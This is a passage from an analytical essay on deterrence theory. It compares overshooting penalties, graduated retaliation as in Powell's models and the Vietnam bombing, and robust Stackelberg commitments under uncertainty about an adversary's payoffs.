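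Cooter advises lawmakers to use a sanction if they know how people should behave but can't measure the harm in each case. He advises charging a price if they can measure the harm but don't know how much of the activity is desirable. The harm-based damages that Polinsky and Shavell favour work like prices, because anyone whose gain exceeds the harm can pay and go ahead.

Cooter's rule concerns unknown harm, but it also applies to unknown gains. The target of extortion already knows it wants no extortion, so it has no reason to look for a penalty at which some threateners would still go ahead. It only has to make the jump in the penalty larger than the most any type of threatener could gain.

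### Massive retaliation and proportional deterrence

In the 1950s the Eisenhower administration applied similar reasoning to war. It let the Soviet Union and China expect a nuclear response to an attack, instead of preparing to match every possible attack with troops on the spot. *Modeling 'Massive Retaliation'* (Zagare and Kilgour, 1993) describes this as a posture that relies only on the threat of escalation. American officials did not have to work out what a particular territory was worth to Moscow, since no territory could be worth a nuclear war.

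In *Perfect Deterrence*, Zagare and Kilgour (2000) describe the wider theory behind this confidence before criticizing it. Many strategists believed that the more terrible a war would be, the less likely it was. In a model by Michael Intriligator and Dagobert Brito, a state attacks if its first strike would destroy so many enemy missiles that it could bear retaliation from the rest. When both sides have very large arsenals, neither can destroy enough missiles, and the chance of a deliberate war falls almost to zero. The model also implies that disarming too far can be dangerous, because a first strike may succeed when each side has few missiles.

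The French general Pierre Gallois, who defended his country's decision to build its own nuclear weapons, asked for much less destructive power. Under his doctrine of proportional deterrence, a weaker country only has to be able to do more damage than its conquest would be worth to the attacker, even if the attacker would survive. If conquering France is worth 100 to an attacker that expects a 50% chance of retaliation, France needs to be able to do more than 200 in damage.

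Gallois's rule requires the defender to estimate what the prize is worth to the attacker, while massive retaliation does not. With nuclear weapons the estimate can be crude, because losing even a few cities would probably outweigh the value of a conquered country. With conventional weapons the threatened damage and the value of the prize may be close, and the threat will not deter an attacker that values the prize more than the defender supposed.

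### When small and large offences cost the same

Punishing minor offences heavily enough to deter any offence leaves little room to punish worse ones more. Stigler observed that a thief who will lose a hand for stealing $5 may as well steal $5,000. If courts execute people for minor assaults, a man who has already committed one has nothing more to lose by committing murder. Economists use the term "marginal deterrence" for the extra discouragement from committing the worse of two offences.

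Suppose every theft carries an expected penalty of $1,000. Stealing $5 then leaves the thief $995 worse off, while stealing $5,000 leaves him $4,000 better off. The flat penalty deters petty theft but encourages anyone who still steals to steal large amounts. Stigler proposed making the expected penalty rise at least as fast as the expected takings. In the 1990s the economists Dilip Mookherjee and Ivan Png formalized the idea in a model where people choose how harmful an act to commit.

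The chance of getting caught also matters. A thief who faces a 10% risk of arrest at each theft has a 65% chance of at least one arrest in ten thefts, so he would rather steal $5,000 once than $500 ten times. The police can offset this by looking harder for people who commit large crimes. According to rough estimates in Becker's article, American courts in 1960 convicted someone for 58% of known murders but 11% of known larcenies. State prisoners served about ten years for murder and less than two for larceny. Becker attributes this pattern to the greater harm murder does, but the pattern also gives a thief good reason not to kill a witness.

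In Selten's model of kidnapping, the kidnapper faces penalty *X* if the hostage goes free. Raising *X* to the penalty for murder deters more kidnappings, but a kidnapper who goes ahead anyway faces no extra penalty for killing the hostage. Similarly, an extortionist who faces ruin for demanding $1,000 has no reason to ask for so little.

Overshooting would prevent all theft and kidnapping if the punishment exceeded the highest gain from *any* version of the offence and everyone responded to it. But Schelling's burglars who steal for fun don't respond to punishment, and neither do people who act in a panic or think they will never be caught. They will commit offences anyway, and the state still wants them to choose the less harmful ones.

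A better reply is to overshoot by different amounts. If no threatener gains more than 100, a target can threaten a punishment of 300 for a demand and 600 for a demand followed by violence. This works only if the target has a worse punishment in reserve. A government that has promised a nuclear response to a border raid has nothing comparable to add for an invasion, which is one reason later strategists wanted limited options.

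### Punishments that nobody expects

Threatening a larger punishment can also make the threatener doubt that the target will impose it. Suppose the threatener sees a 50% chance that the target will impose a punishment of 300. The expected punishment is 150, which deters every type. If the target raises the threatened punishment to 3,000 but the threatener then sees only a 2% chance of it, the expected punishment falls to 60, and types that gain more than 60 go ahead.

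Zagare and Kilgour distinguish two properties of a threat to retaliate. It is *capable* if the other side would rather leave things as they are than suffer the retaliation, and *credible* if the side making it would rather carry it out than give in. Kilgour and Zagare (2007) point out in *Explaining Limited Conflicts* that Britain's threat to defend Belgium in 1914 may well have been capable. But the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, did not think Britain would fight.

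Their model has two levels of conflict. The threatener decides whether to make a demand. If it does, the target can concede, respond in kind or escalate. If the target responds in kind, the threatener can stop there, leaving a limited conflict, or escalate. If the threatener escalates, the target must give way or escalate too. If the target escalates immediately, the threatener must give way or escalate too.

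A *hard* threatener prefers all-out war to giving way once the target has escalated, and a *soft* one does not. A target that relies on massive retaliation would rather fight an all-out war than give way to an escalation, but would rather concede than fight a limited war. The table uses Kilgour and Zagare's illustrative payoffs for such a target. If the threatener makes no demand, the target gets 100 and the threatener gets 60.

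| Target's response to a demand | Hard threatener | Soft threatener |
|---|---|---|
| Concede | target 50, threatener 100 | target 50, threatener 100 |
| Respond in kind | limited conflict: target 40, threatener 40 | limited conflict: target 40, threatener 40 |
| Escalate | all-out conflict: target 30, threatener 25 | threatener gives way: target 90, threatener 20 |

Against a hard threatener, the target does best by conceding. The threatener foresees this, makes its demand and gets 100 instead of 60. If the threatener escalated, the target would fight an all-out war (worth 30 to it) rather than give way (worth 20), but the threatener never needs to escalate. Against a soft threatener, the target would escalate and get 90. The threatener would get 20, so it makes no demand.

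When both sides know each other's preferences, deterrence works only if the threatener is soft or the target is willing to fight at both levels. If the target preferred a limited war to conceding, responding in kind would be worth 60 to it instead of 40. The target would then respond, so even a hard threatener would expect more from doing nothing (60) than from making a demand (40).

The model also gives some support for overshooting. If the target can make all-out conflict destructive enough to lower its value to the threatener from 25 to below 20, a hard threatener becomes a soft one. Deterrence then works even if the target dreads the war just as much, but only because the target would take the first step towards a war that neither side wants, counting on the threatener to give way.

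The threatener is usually unsure what the target will do. If it expects the target either to concede or to escalate, then with these payoffs a hard threatener gains on average by making a demand when it puts the chance of escalation below 53%, and a soft threatener when it puts the chance below 50%. *Modeling 'massive retaliation'* therefore finds that, under uncertainty, even a threatener that wants to avoid all-out war may rationally start a crisis, and a target that would rather not fight may rationally escalate.

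Some early strategists answered that the target of an attack should seem willing to act irrationally. Bernard Brodie, one of the founders of nuclear strategy, wrote that the enemy must expect "us to be vindictive and irrational if he attacks us". Zagare (2023) objects in *Double deterrence* that this theory treats leaders as rational when they are being deterred but irrational when they are deterring others. Committing to the response beforehand avoids the contradiction. A punishment can also be credible even if it would hurt the punisher badly. Slantchev rejects the common claim that a credible threat has to hurt the other side more than the side carrying it out. By Zagare and Kilgour's definition, credibility depends on whether the side making the threat would rather carry it out than give in.

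In *Perfect Deterrence Theory*, Zagare concludes that retaliation deters no one unless conflict would do some minimum amount of harm, and that beyond a maximum, more harm adds nothing to deterrence. When a state is trying to protect an ally, greater harm can even make deterrence more likely to fail. Zagare therefore recommends a force that can do enough damage to deter an attack but not so much that nobody believes the state would use it. This is close to what Gallois wanted, although he reasoned differently.

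The historical evidence fits this view better than it fits unlimited overkill, but it isn't decisive. The absence of nuclear war between the United States and the Soviet Union seems to support the strategists who trusted in high costs, but fear of ruin can't be the whole explanation, because the United States also refrained from attacking in the 1950s, when it had clear nuclear superiority. Zagare cites a 2002 study by Vesna Danilovic in which a state's interests in a region predicted the success of deterrence better than coercive bargaining tactics did. That supports the emphasis on credibility, though Zagare is assessing a theory he helped create, and the study does not directly test whether a larger punishment would have worked less well.

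### Punishing people who stayed within the line

Craswell's infinite penalty was harmless only because he assumed that courts never make mistakes. If a firm that keeps its risk of a leak at 1% might still be found liable, every increase in the penalty gives it a reason to be more careful than the law requires, or to leave the business. Suppose 1% of people who obey a rule are punished by mistake. Each of them then faces an expected loss of 3 if the punishment is 300, and 30 if it is 3,000. Someone whose lawful business close to the legal limit is worth 20 would keep it going under the smaller punishment but close it under the larger one.

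Mistaken punishment also weakens deterrence. Stigler notes that convicting innocent people encourages crime, because obeying the law then offers less protection from punishment. Becker added in a later lecture that the state should consider the risk of punishing innocent people when it replaces police with harsher penalties. In conflicts between states, punishing the wrong party may also provoke retaliation.

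Courts can limit the damage by demanding stronger evidence before imposing a severe penalty. But this makes convictions rarer, so the penalty has to rise again to deter as much as before. Stigler suggests compensating acquitted defendants for the cost of their defense, but this doesn't help people who are wrongly convicted. A target can also threaten retaliation only for acts that people are unlikely to commit by accident. Sending a ransom note is such an act, but paying a bill late is not, because an honest customer may easily do it.

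### Where overshooting is still the better choice

Overshooting is most useful when the greediest type's gain is hard to estimate and the target wants no offences at all. A huge penalty also stops offences that do more good than harm, such as speeding to a hospital. In Becker's model, too, the best penalty is high enough to eliminate offences altogether if catching and punishing offenders costs nothing and every offence does more harm than good. Stigler doubts that society places any value on a murderer's gain, and a target can take the same view of an extortionist's.

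The punishment should also be cheap for the punisher, so that people expect it to be carried out. Confiscating an extortionist's fortune meets this condition because, as Stigler points out, seizing all of an offender's property may cost the state little more than collecting a moderate fine. Prison remains available for extortionists who also hurt someone, so an extortionist who already faces confiscation still has a reason to avoid violence.

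Even then, the state can't make up for a very low chance of conviction, because it can't take more than the offender owns. If an extortionist has $50,000 and the police catch one in a hundred, the expected penalty is $500, too little to deter a demand for $1,000. The police would have to catch more than one in fifty. A nuclear-armed state, by contrast, can do far more damage than a border raid was worth, but patrols sometimes stray across borders, and an adversary may reasonably doubt that anyone would start a nuclear war over a stray patrol.

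## Retaliating in limited steps

An adversary that doubts anyone would start a nuclear war over a stray patrol may still believe a threat of smaller punishment, such as the loss of one ship. The target of the patrols can impose this punishment, see whether the patrols stop, and do more if they don't. It doesn't need to know beforehand what the patrols are worth to the other side, because each reaction gives it some idea.

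### The price of finding out

Suppose an offence brings the threatener the same benefit every month, somewhere between 0 and 100. The target imposes a penalty of 10 in the first month and adds 10 each month until the offence stops. A threatener whose benefit is 35 offends for three months and stops before the penalty reaches 40. The target now knows that the benefit is between 30 and 40, and has imposed no penalty above 30.

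But the threatener made profits of 25, 15 and 5 in those three months. Larger steps leave the threatener less to gain, but the target also learns less from them.

| Monthly increase in the penalty | Total profit of a type with benefit 35 | Total profit of a type with benefit 95 | Target learns the benefit to within |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 405 | 10 |
| 25 | 10 | 135 | 25 |
| 50 | none | 45 | 50 |

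A penalty of 100 from the start would have made the offence unprofitable for every type. Limited steps reveal a type's indifference point but don't deter the initial offence, so they suit a target that can't credibly threaten the larger penalty or fears imposing it by mistake.

The threatener in this example stops as soon as it would start to lose. But a threatener that expects the target to give in first may carry on at a loss, so the target has to judge how long the threatener will hold out.

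### Powell's model of limited retaliation

*Nuclear Deterrence and the Strategy of Limited Retaliation* (Powell, 1989) analyses this contest between nuclear states, in which each does limited damage to make its threat of further damage more credible. *The strategy of limited retaliation* (Powell, 2009) contrasts this with massive retaliation. A state that has suffered a limited strike may restrain its reply for fear of losing what it has left, whereas after an unlimited strike it has little reason to hold back. The approach also differs from brinkmanship, in which the options vary in their risk of disaster rather than in the punishment they inflict.

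The model is a game of sequential bargaining with incomplete information. The states act in turn, each seeing what the other has done so far, and neither is sure of the other's resolve. *A Survey of Game Theory Models on Peace and War* (O'Neill, 1990) explains that resolve in Powell's models is either high or low, and that a government raises the other side's estimate of its resolve by staying in the conflict. The models define resolve as a ratio between certain differences in a state's payoffs, so the amount of pain a state can bear means little until it is compared with what the state stands to win.

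A simplified example shows how bearing damage reveals resolve. Suppose the target thinks high and low resolve are equally likely. A threatener with high resolve always stays in after a limited strike, while one with low resolve stays in 40% of the time. If the threatener stays in after one strike, the probability that its resolve is high rises from 50% to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4), or about 71%. It rises to 86% after two strikes and 94% after three. At some point the target may conclude that it can't outlast the threatener, and give way.

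Powell finds that states prefer relatively small, less destructive options. A smaller strike can be the better option even if it is less likely to work, because the adversary's reply would do less damage. Suppose a state gains 60 if its strike makes the adversary back down, and suffers 30 of damage in reply if it doesn't. The strike is worthwhile only if it has more than a one-in-three chance of working. If a smaller strike would bring a reply of only 5, the chance has to be only more than one in thirteen. A large strike that works half the time is worth 15 on average, while a small one that works 40% of the time is worth 21. If the small one worked only 30% of the time, it would be worth slightly less than the large one. The adversary also has more reason to expect a small strike, because the state risks less damage by using it.

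For the same reason, Powell concludes that smaller options may make a nuclear exchange more likely. In this example, a government that sees a one-in-five chance of success would use the small option but not the large one, so without the small option it would not have acted. Powell also finds that states want counterforce options (strikes on the adversary's weapons) even if these can't limit the total damage the adversary can do.

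Powell also finds that uncertainty may considerably strengthen deterrence. Suppose a challenger gains 40 if the target gives way and loses 60 if the target fights back. A challenger that knows the target will give way makes its demand. If it thinks the target is equally likely to fight or give way, it expects to lose 10 and leaves the target alone, even if the target would have given way. A target with low resolve can thus benefit from the challenger's ignorance, although one with high resolve may have to fight because the challenger thought it was weak.

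O'Neill doubts that governments could carry out such schemes, and asks why observers don't treat a show of strength as a sign of weakness, since weak states have more need to look strong. O'Neill describes a model by the economist Barry Nalebuff in which a state gains 1/4 by acting and pays a hidden cost between 0 and 1. The state also gains from a reputation for low costs. In one equilibrium, states with costs below 1/2 act, and observers correctly infer that their costs are in that range. In another, no state acts, because observers would take any action as a sign of the highest possible cost, and so observers learn nothing. Nalebuff rules out the second equilibrium because a state with a cost above 1/2 could not gain by acting, however favourably observers reacted, so observers have no good reason to infer such a high cost from action.

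### Firmness and restraint

Powell's states choose whether to stay in the conflict. In Langlois's *Modeling Deterrence and International Crises* (1989), each side repeatedly chooses a level of hostility in a continuous version of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Both sides care about the present situation and how today's choice will affect the other side's later ones.

Langlois defines a deterrence strategy as one that promises retaliation in kind, so that aggression brings no gain, and inflicts growing losses on an opponent that escalates. If one side adopts such a strategy, the other can do no better than to act similarly. Provided that the two sides' threats contain "a fair mix of firmness and restraint", cooperation is then stable, meaning that they return to it after a disturbance.

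A much simpler model than Langlois's shows why both are necessary. Suppose each unit of hostility gives the attacker a payoff of 1 and the victim a payoff of -2, and each side responds to the other's last hostile act with a fixed multiple of it. The table shows the attacker's total payoff from a single attack of size 10 if it then returns to peace, and what follows an accidental attack of the same size if both sides keep responding.

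| Size of reply relative to the attack | Attacker's net gain from one attack | Next three replies after an accident |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2 | 4, 1.6, 0.6 |
| 0.8 | −6 | 8, 6.4, 5.1 |
| 1 | −10 | 10, 10, 10 |
| 1.2 | −14 | 12, 14.4, 17.3 |

Attacks are unprofitable if the target retaliates at a multiple above one-half, and exchanges started by accident die out if the multiple is below 1. A multiple of 0.8 meets both conditions. With this multiple, the attacker loses more from larger attacks, and an attack of 50 leaves it 30 worse off.

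The right multiple still depends on the attacker's payoffs. If each unit of hostility earns the attacker 1.9, the reply must be more than 0.95 times the attack to deter it. At a multiple of 0.95, hostility after an accident takes about 14 replies to fall by half, compared with four at a multiple of 0.8. If each unit earns more than 2, no multiple that lets accidents die out will deter the attacker. The target therefore needs to know that the attacker's gain is below some limit, but doesn't need an exact figure.

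### Graduated pressure in Vietnam

The United States tested limited steps on a huge scale in Vietnam. President Lyndon Johnson's administration wanted to stop the Communist North from taking over South Vietnam without drawing China or the Soviet Union into the war. From 1965 it gradually intensified its bombing of the North while sending more and more troops to fight in the South. The United States took the target's role on South Vietnam's behalf and had to stop an offence already under way.

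The political scientist Mueller (1980) writes in *The Search for the "Breaking Point" in Vietnam* that American strategy assumed enough punishment would break North Vietnam's will. Nobody knew how much would be enough, but officials made forecasts. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara gave even odds of success by early 1967, and John McNaughton, one of his assistant secretaries, gave even odds by 1968.

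Mueller thinks the assumption was reasonable. The United States was not trying to overthrow the government in Hanoi, so that government could give up the fight in the South and survive. Vietnam's Communists had accepted a partition of the country in 1954, and in Korea the Communist side had settled for roughly the prewar border. In 1965 McNamara accepted a CIA assessment that Hanoi would probably change its strategy, at least for a while, if it came under damaging attack and saw no prospect of winning soon or outlasting the Americans.

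The Pentagon's own war games had cast doubt on limited bombing. According to the Hoover Institution's record for the *Sigma I-64 Final Report*, government, military and intelligence officials met from April 6 to 9, 1964, in three teams of about 15, to test the strategies proposed for an escalating conflict in Vietnam. In the games that year, specialists on Southeast Asia who played the North answered limited bombing by sending large numbers of soldiers into the South's Central Highlands. War on the Rocks quotes the director of the 1964 game, who thought the North could probably "absorb any quantity of punishment" that South Vietnam could then deliver by air and commando raids. He was not assessing American bombers, but players in a 1966 game were still arguing about how bombing could bring the North to negotiate.

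Ford's CIA history, in *The US Decision to Go Big*, says that policymakers ignored game results and intelligence estimates that did not support their enthusiasm for bombing. The Hoover Institution also finds little evidence that the games influenced policy. Officials had some excuse for discounting the games, which could only show what American experts expected Hanoi to do.

### How much the North would bear

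Mueller tried to measure the punishment by estimating Communist battle deaths. The US Defense Department officially counted 950,765 from 1965 to 1974, but officers had strong incentives to exaggerate, and Pentagon analysts who checked captured documents thought the count was at least 30% too high. Mueller estimated 500,000 to 600,000. The North's commander, Vo Nguyen Giap, agreed in a 1969 interview that losses had already reached half a million.

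Mueller divides these deaths by 20 million, which is the North's population of 16 million plus an allowance for its supporters in the South. The other figures come from a data set of 100 international wars since 1816.

| Side and war | Battle deaths as a share of prewar population |
|---|---|
| China and North Korea together, Korean War | under 0.2% |
| Japan, Second World War | 1.4% |
| **Vietnamese Communists, 1965–1974** | **2.5–3%** |
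| France, First World War | 3.3% |
| Germany and the Soviet Union, Second World War | 4.4% each |
| Paraguay, Chaco War of 1932–1935 | 5.6% |

Hardly any of the hundreds of participants in these wars lost even 2% of their population, and most that did were fighting for survival in the world wars. The exact Vietnamese figure is uncertain. Nguyen and Preston (2025) warn in *The War in Numbers* that most statistics on the war are problematic, except those on American troops and casualties. The figure also depends on which population is used. Dividing by all 30 million Vietnamese gives 1.7% to 2%, still higher than Japan's share.

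Mueller concludes that American planners made a reasonable bet against an almost unique opponent. North Vietnam's breaking point may have been only a little higher, at the deaths of 4% or 5% of its population, or it may have been close to extermination. Mueller found no convincing evidence that the North was ever near it. Henry Kissinger, who negotiated with Hanoi for President Nixon, often complained that North Vietnam could not be "the only country in the world without a breaking point". Mueller agrees that it must have had one, but does not accept that the United States could have reached it with the sacrifices it was willing to make.

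### Too gradual, or never enough?

One explanation for the failure is that the small steps gave the North time to disperse, rebuild and get used to each new level of bombing, whereas a sudden heavy blow might have succeeded. Admiral U.S.G. Sharp and the British counterinsurgency expert Robert Thompson argued that the massive bombing of Hanoi in late 1972 had broken the enemy's will, and that the United States had failed to press its advantage. The historian Guenter Lewy suggested that surprise and massed strength, along with better security for the South's population, might have changed the outcome.

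The North adapted. After years of trying, American planes destroyed the Thanh Hoa bridge on May 13, 1972. It was back in use by July, and there was a bypass 200 yards away in any case.

The other explanation is that the North valued victory more than anything the United States was prepared to take from it. Richard Betts of the Brookings Institution, in a comment published with Mueller's article, argued that the North saw the South as part of itself, so its desire for unification may have been close to absolute. Hanoi would rather fight indefinitely than lose, but the American public eventually preferred to accept defeat. Frederick Brown of the State Department added that unification defined the North's national purpose. Mueller replied that Hanoi could always have withdrawn to its own territory and tried again later, an option Japan did not have in 1945. That makes Hanoi's persistence even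 more surprising, but it doesn't show that a larger or faster punishment would have worked.

The North's persistence alone can't show whether a harder strike at the start would have stopped it. Suppose a threatener gains 60 a month from an offence, and the target slowly raises the monthly penalty to 100. If the threatener uses the time to halve the damage, it never suffers more than 50 a month and carries on, although a sudden penalty of 100 would have stopped it. A threatener that gains 1,000 a month would also carry on, even without reducing the damage. The target sees the same behaviour in both cases, but striking harder at the start would have helped only in the first.

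The peace accord of January 1973 is more informative because it followed the heaviest bombing of Hanoi. It let North Vietnamese divisions stay in the South, a concession that Mueller notes the United States had already made before the North's offensive in the spring of 1972. If the bombing had broken the North's will, Hanoi should have had to give up something essential. Betts thinks the bombing made Hanoi postpone its goals, but Hanoi never abandoned them, and its forces won the war in 1975.

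This favours the second explanation, though it can't show what an equally heavy attack would have achieved in 1965, before the North had built up its defences. Such an attack would also have carried a greater risk of war with China. The Department of Defense's *To Hanoi and Back*, a history of the air war, says that fear of Chinese intervention greatly limited the use of B-52 bombers over the North for much of the war.

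### When small steps only give time

In the simplified example of Powell's model, three strikes raise the probability that the threatener has high resolve from 50% to 94%, because most threateners with low resolve would have dropped out. If the strikes are so weak that even low-resolve threateners stay in 90% of the time, three strikes raise it only to 58%. A small step yields information when it hurts enough that different types would react differently and the target can see the reaction; otherwise, it mostly gives the other side time.

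The early bombing of North Vietnam was a weak test of this kind. Southern guerrillas were doing most of the fighting, and the U.S. Intellectual History Blog (2017) points out that the bombing hardly affected what the North was doing, so Hanoi had no compelling reason to respond. Even a government with little resolve could have carried on. Hanoi's persistence in 1965 therefore revealed little, and an official who thought it was close to breaking could go on thinking so. The losses of the next few years were a much better test, since few governments on record had accepted so many deaths, but by then the war had killed hundreds of thousands of people.

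A target that punishes in small steps also reveals its own resolve. Ho Chi Minh, North Vietnam's president, predicted that the Americans would kill ten of his people for every soldier they lost and would still tire first. After the Communists' Tet offensive in 1968, Washington authorized no further troop increases, and it stopped bombing the North later that year. O'Neill cites Wallace Thies's study of American signalling during the war as evidence against elaborate schemes for showing resolve through military build-ups and attacks.

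The target's own payoffs can change while it waits for a response. The report on the first 1964 game warned that the strategy appeared to need strong backing from Congress and the public, and both lost patience as the costs grew. Mueller adds that South Vietnam became less valuable to the United States after 1965, because the defeat of Indonesia's Communists and China's turn inward during the Cultural Revolution made further Communist advances in the region less likely.

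## Committing with a margin for error

A target that fixes its response beforehand has to rely on its estimates of the threatener's payoffs, because it can't learn from the threatener's reactions as it could if it retaliated in steps. These estimates are usually ranges. For example, the target may be fairly sure that the threatener stands to gain between 40 and 60, but not know the exact figure. *Robust design* means choosing a rule that works acceptably for every payoff in the range, even if another rule would work better for the most likely payoff.

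Game theorists have worked out much of the theory of games in which one player commits first. Their results give that player a reason to keep a margin from the indifference point and a way to calculate its size.

### Why the best commitment sits on an edge

In a Stackelberg game, a *leader* commits to a strategy, and a *follower* sees the commitment and chooses a reply. The economist Heinrich von Stackelberg introduced the model in 1934 for firms deciding how much to produce. Here the target is the leader and the threatener is the follower.

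The table shows a small game from Conitzer's *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (2016), with the leader's payoff first in each pair.

| | Follower plays Left | Follower plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays Up | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Leader plays Down | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

If nobody can commit, the leader plays Up, which is better for it whatever the follower does. The follower expects this and plays Left, so each gets 1. If the leader can commit to Down, it gets 2, because the follower then prefers Right. Just announcing Down would not work, since the leader would want to switch to Up.

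The leader can do better still by committing to a mixture. If it plays Down 51% of the time, the follower expects 0.51 from Right and 0.49 from Left, so it still plays Right, and the leader averages 2.49. The leader's average rises as the share of Down falls, reaching 2.5 at 50% if the follower still plays Right. But at 50% the follower is indifferent, and if it plays Left, the leader averages only 0.5.

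The best commitments tend to lie on such edges. While the follower's reply stays the same, the leader's expected payoff changes linearly as probability shifts from one option to another, so it is highest at one end of the range. At that end, the leader has either stopped randomizing or reached the point where the follower is about to switch replies.

The usual solution, the strong Stackelberg equilibrium, assumes that an indifferent follower picks the reply the leader prefers. For a target, this means assuming that a threatener with nothing to gain will stay away. This assumption greatly affects the target's expected payoff in Schelling's example, where nine adversaries in ten need a one-in-five chance of punishment to deter them and the tenth defies the target regardless. At exactly one in five, that payoff is 0.7 if the indifferent adversaries comply and −2 if they defy the target.

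### Pure or unstable

Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026), in *Pure or Unstable*, call an equilibrium unstable if the follower has another reply that is just as good for itself but worse for the leader. They prove that in almost all games with finitely many options, the leader has a single best commitment, and this commitment is unstable if it requires randomizing. "Almost all" means that if you draw the leader's payoffs at random from any continuous distribution, the chance of an exception is zero. If you draw the follower's payoffs at random too, a best commitment that doesn't require randomizing is stable.

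For example, suppose the leader chooses between two rows and the follower between two columns, and the follower gets 1 for matching the leader's choice and 0 otherwise. The follower is indifferent when the leader plays each row half the time, so it switches columns at that point. Let the leader's payoffs be *a* and *b* in the top row and *c* and *d* in the bottom row. At the switching point, the leader averages (*a* + *c*)/2 if the follower plays the left column and (*b* + *d*)/2 if it plays the right. The tie is harmless only if these averages are equal, which almost never happens when the payoffs are drawn at random.

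The damage is also unlikely to be tiny. If the leader's payoffs are random numbers between −*W* and *W*, the chance that its best commitment is mixed and the wrong reply lowers its payoff by less than a small amount *ε* is at most proportional to *ε*/*W*. Large losses aren't necessarily common, though, because the best commitment is often pure.

An earlier theorem by Bernhard von Stengel and Shmuel Zamir seems more reassuring. In almost all games, a leader can get as close as it likes to its ideal payoff, even if the follower breaks ties against it. It does this by moving its commitment slightly away from the point where the follower is indifferent, as with the 51% commitment. Bulinski and colleagues accept this but point out that a slightly careless follower can still do the leader great harm. If the leader plays Down 51% of the time, the follower gives up only 0.02 by playing Left, while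 the leader loses 2.

Zero-sum games avoid the problem, because two replies that are equally good for the follower must be equally good for the leader. But threats are not zero-sum, since carrying one out hurts both sides. Pure commitments can also avoid the problem. If Bob never pays, Alice loses $500 by pressing her button, so she isn't close to indifferent. A target that randomizes accepts some fragility so that it can be more lenient. That leniency may spare honest opponents, or save the target from punishing adversaries that nothing would deter.

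### Stepping back from the edge

Threateners usually have to estimate a target's strategy from its past behavior. *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation* (Muthukumar and Sahai, 2019) studies a follower who estimates the leader's mixture from a limited number of past moves. In one game, a leader that plays its first option with probability *p* gets *p* if the follower believes this probability is at most one-half, and −*p* otherwise. The ideal commitment is one-half, which would be worth 1/2 if the follower knew it. But the share in the record is as likely to be above one-half as below it, so the leader averages zero. A longer record doesn't help, because the observed share gets closer to one-half but is still above it about half the time.

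The remedy is to move the commitment slightly into the region where the adversary's strictly best reply is the one the leader wants. The move can be smaller when the record is longer, and the leader's payoff provably approaches the ideal as the record grows.

The same adjustment works for Schelling's adversaries. Suppose each adversary has seen how the target responded to 30 earlier acts of defiance, and the deterrable adversaries comply only if the target punished more than a fifth of those acts.

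| Target's actual chance of punishing | Target's payoff if adversaries know it | Share of deterrable adversaries who comply after seeing 30 cases | Target's payoff in that case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.70 (if ties go its way) | 39% | −0.94 |
| 30% | 0.60 | 84% | 0.03 |
| 40% | 0.50 | 98% | 0.42 |
| 50% | 0.40 | over 99% | 0.40 |

A 20% punishment rate is the worst in the table when the adversary has to estimate the rate, although it would be the best against a perfectly informed adversary. Doubling the rate to 40% recovers most of the loss. Above 40%, the target mainly punishes more of the adversaries who would have defied it anyway.

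Muthukumar and Sahai also simulated random security games in which a defender can guard one of five sites and an attacker picks one to attack. The textbook commitment did badly on average, and the adjusted one did much better, even when the attacker had a very long record of observations to study. The adjusted commitment's shortfall from the ideal payoff was roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of observations, so halving the shortfall took about four times as many observations.

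The method requires more observations than the leader has options, and it works less well if the safe region comes to a sharp point, because a step away from one edge may then lead towards another. A leader also can't expect much benefit from keeping its strategy obscure. In one zero-sum example, a follower that had seen only one move misjudged the strategy often enough to raise the leader's average payoff from 1/2 to 3/4, but this advantage shrank quickly as the follower saw more moves.

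A follower may also choose a poor reply for reasons unrelated to the record. *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria* (Gan, Han and colleagues, 2023) therefore makes no assumption about the cause. The leader treats any reply that gives the follower a payoff within *δ* of its best as possible, and plans for the one that would hurt the leader most.

In Conitzer's game, suppose *δ* is 0.1. If the leader plays Down 55% of the time, the follower gets 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.1 more from Right than from Left, so a follower willing to give up anything less than 0.1 still plays Right. The leader averages 2.45 instead of the ideal 2.5, giving up 0.05 to remove the risk of losing 2.

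This margin also covers mistakes about the follower's payoffs. If the leader's estimate of each payoff is off by less than 0.05, the follower's true best reply can look at most 0.1 worse than the apparent best, so the leader has planned for it.

How much the leader loses by allowing a margin depends on how strongly it can influence the follower. Let *Δ* be the largest advantage that the leader's commitment can give to any reply it chooses. Gan and colleagues prove that if payoffs run from 0 to 1 and *δ* is smaller than *Δ*, planning for near-best replies lowers the leader's payoff by at most *δ*/*Δ*. The leader can stay within this bound by using the commitment that most strongly favours the reply it wants with probability *δ*/*Δ*, and its ideal commitment otherwise. A target with powerful means of punishment therefore loses little by allowing a generous margin. If the target can barely make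 threats unprofitable, even a small margin may use up most of the benefit of committing.

Finding the exact commitment is computationally hard when the follower has many possible replies, though not for a threatener that is only deciding whether to make a single demand. *Machine Learning Techniques for Stackelberg Security Games* (De Nittis and Trovò, 2018) describes a cruder method called MATCH. It requires that if the follower departs from its best reply, the leader loses at most a fixed multiple of what the follower loses. In Conitzer's game the leader always loses 2 when the follower switches from Right to Left, so with a multiple of 20 the follower must lose at least 0.1 by switching. To ensure this, the leader again plays Down 55% of the time.

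### A range of possible gains

When the target is very uncertain about the adversary's payoffs, it can base its commitment on the range they might fall in. In *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games and Extension to Limited Lookahead*, Kroer, Farina and Sandholm (2017) let each of the follower's payoffs lie anywhere in an interval and look for the commitment that gives the leader the best worst-case outcome. They considered requiring that one reply be best for the follower at every payoff in the intervals, but rejected this because such a commitment may not exist. Similarly, a target with limited means of punishment may be unable to deter every type of adversary, and then has to plan for the attacks it can't prevent.

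Planning is harder still when several threateners respond to one another, because the same commitment can lead to more than one stable pattern of behaviour. The leader in *Stackelberg Games with a Robust Leader* (2026) prepares for the worst of these patterns, but a small change in the leader's strategy can sharply change which patterns are possible.

This example shows how the width of the range affects the choice. Suppose the target loses 100 if it is attacked. Keeping a punishment of size *r* ready reduces its payoff by 0.5*r*, whether or not anyone attacks. A threatener attacks if it would gain more than *r*.

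If the gain lies between 40 and 60, the target should choose *r* = 60. It then loses 30 and suffers no attacks. At *r* = 55 it would lose 2.5 less, but any type with a gain above 55 would attack, and the target would lose another 100. At *r* = 65 it would waste 2.5. Setting *r* 5 too low can therefore do 39 times as much harm as setting it 5 too high, so a target unsure of the upper limit has good reason to set *r* a little above its estimate.

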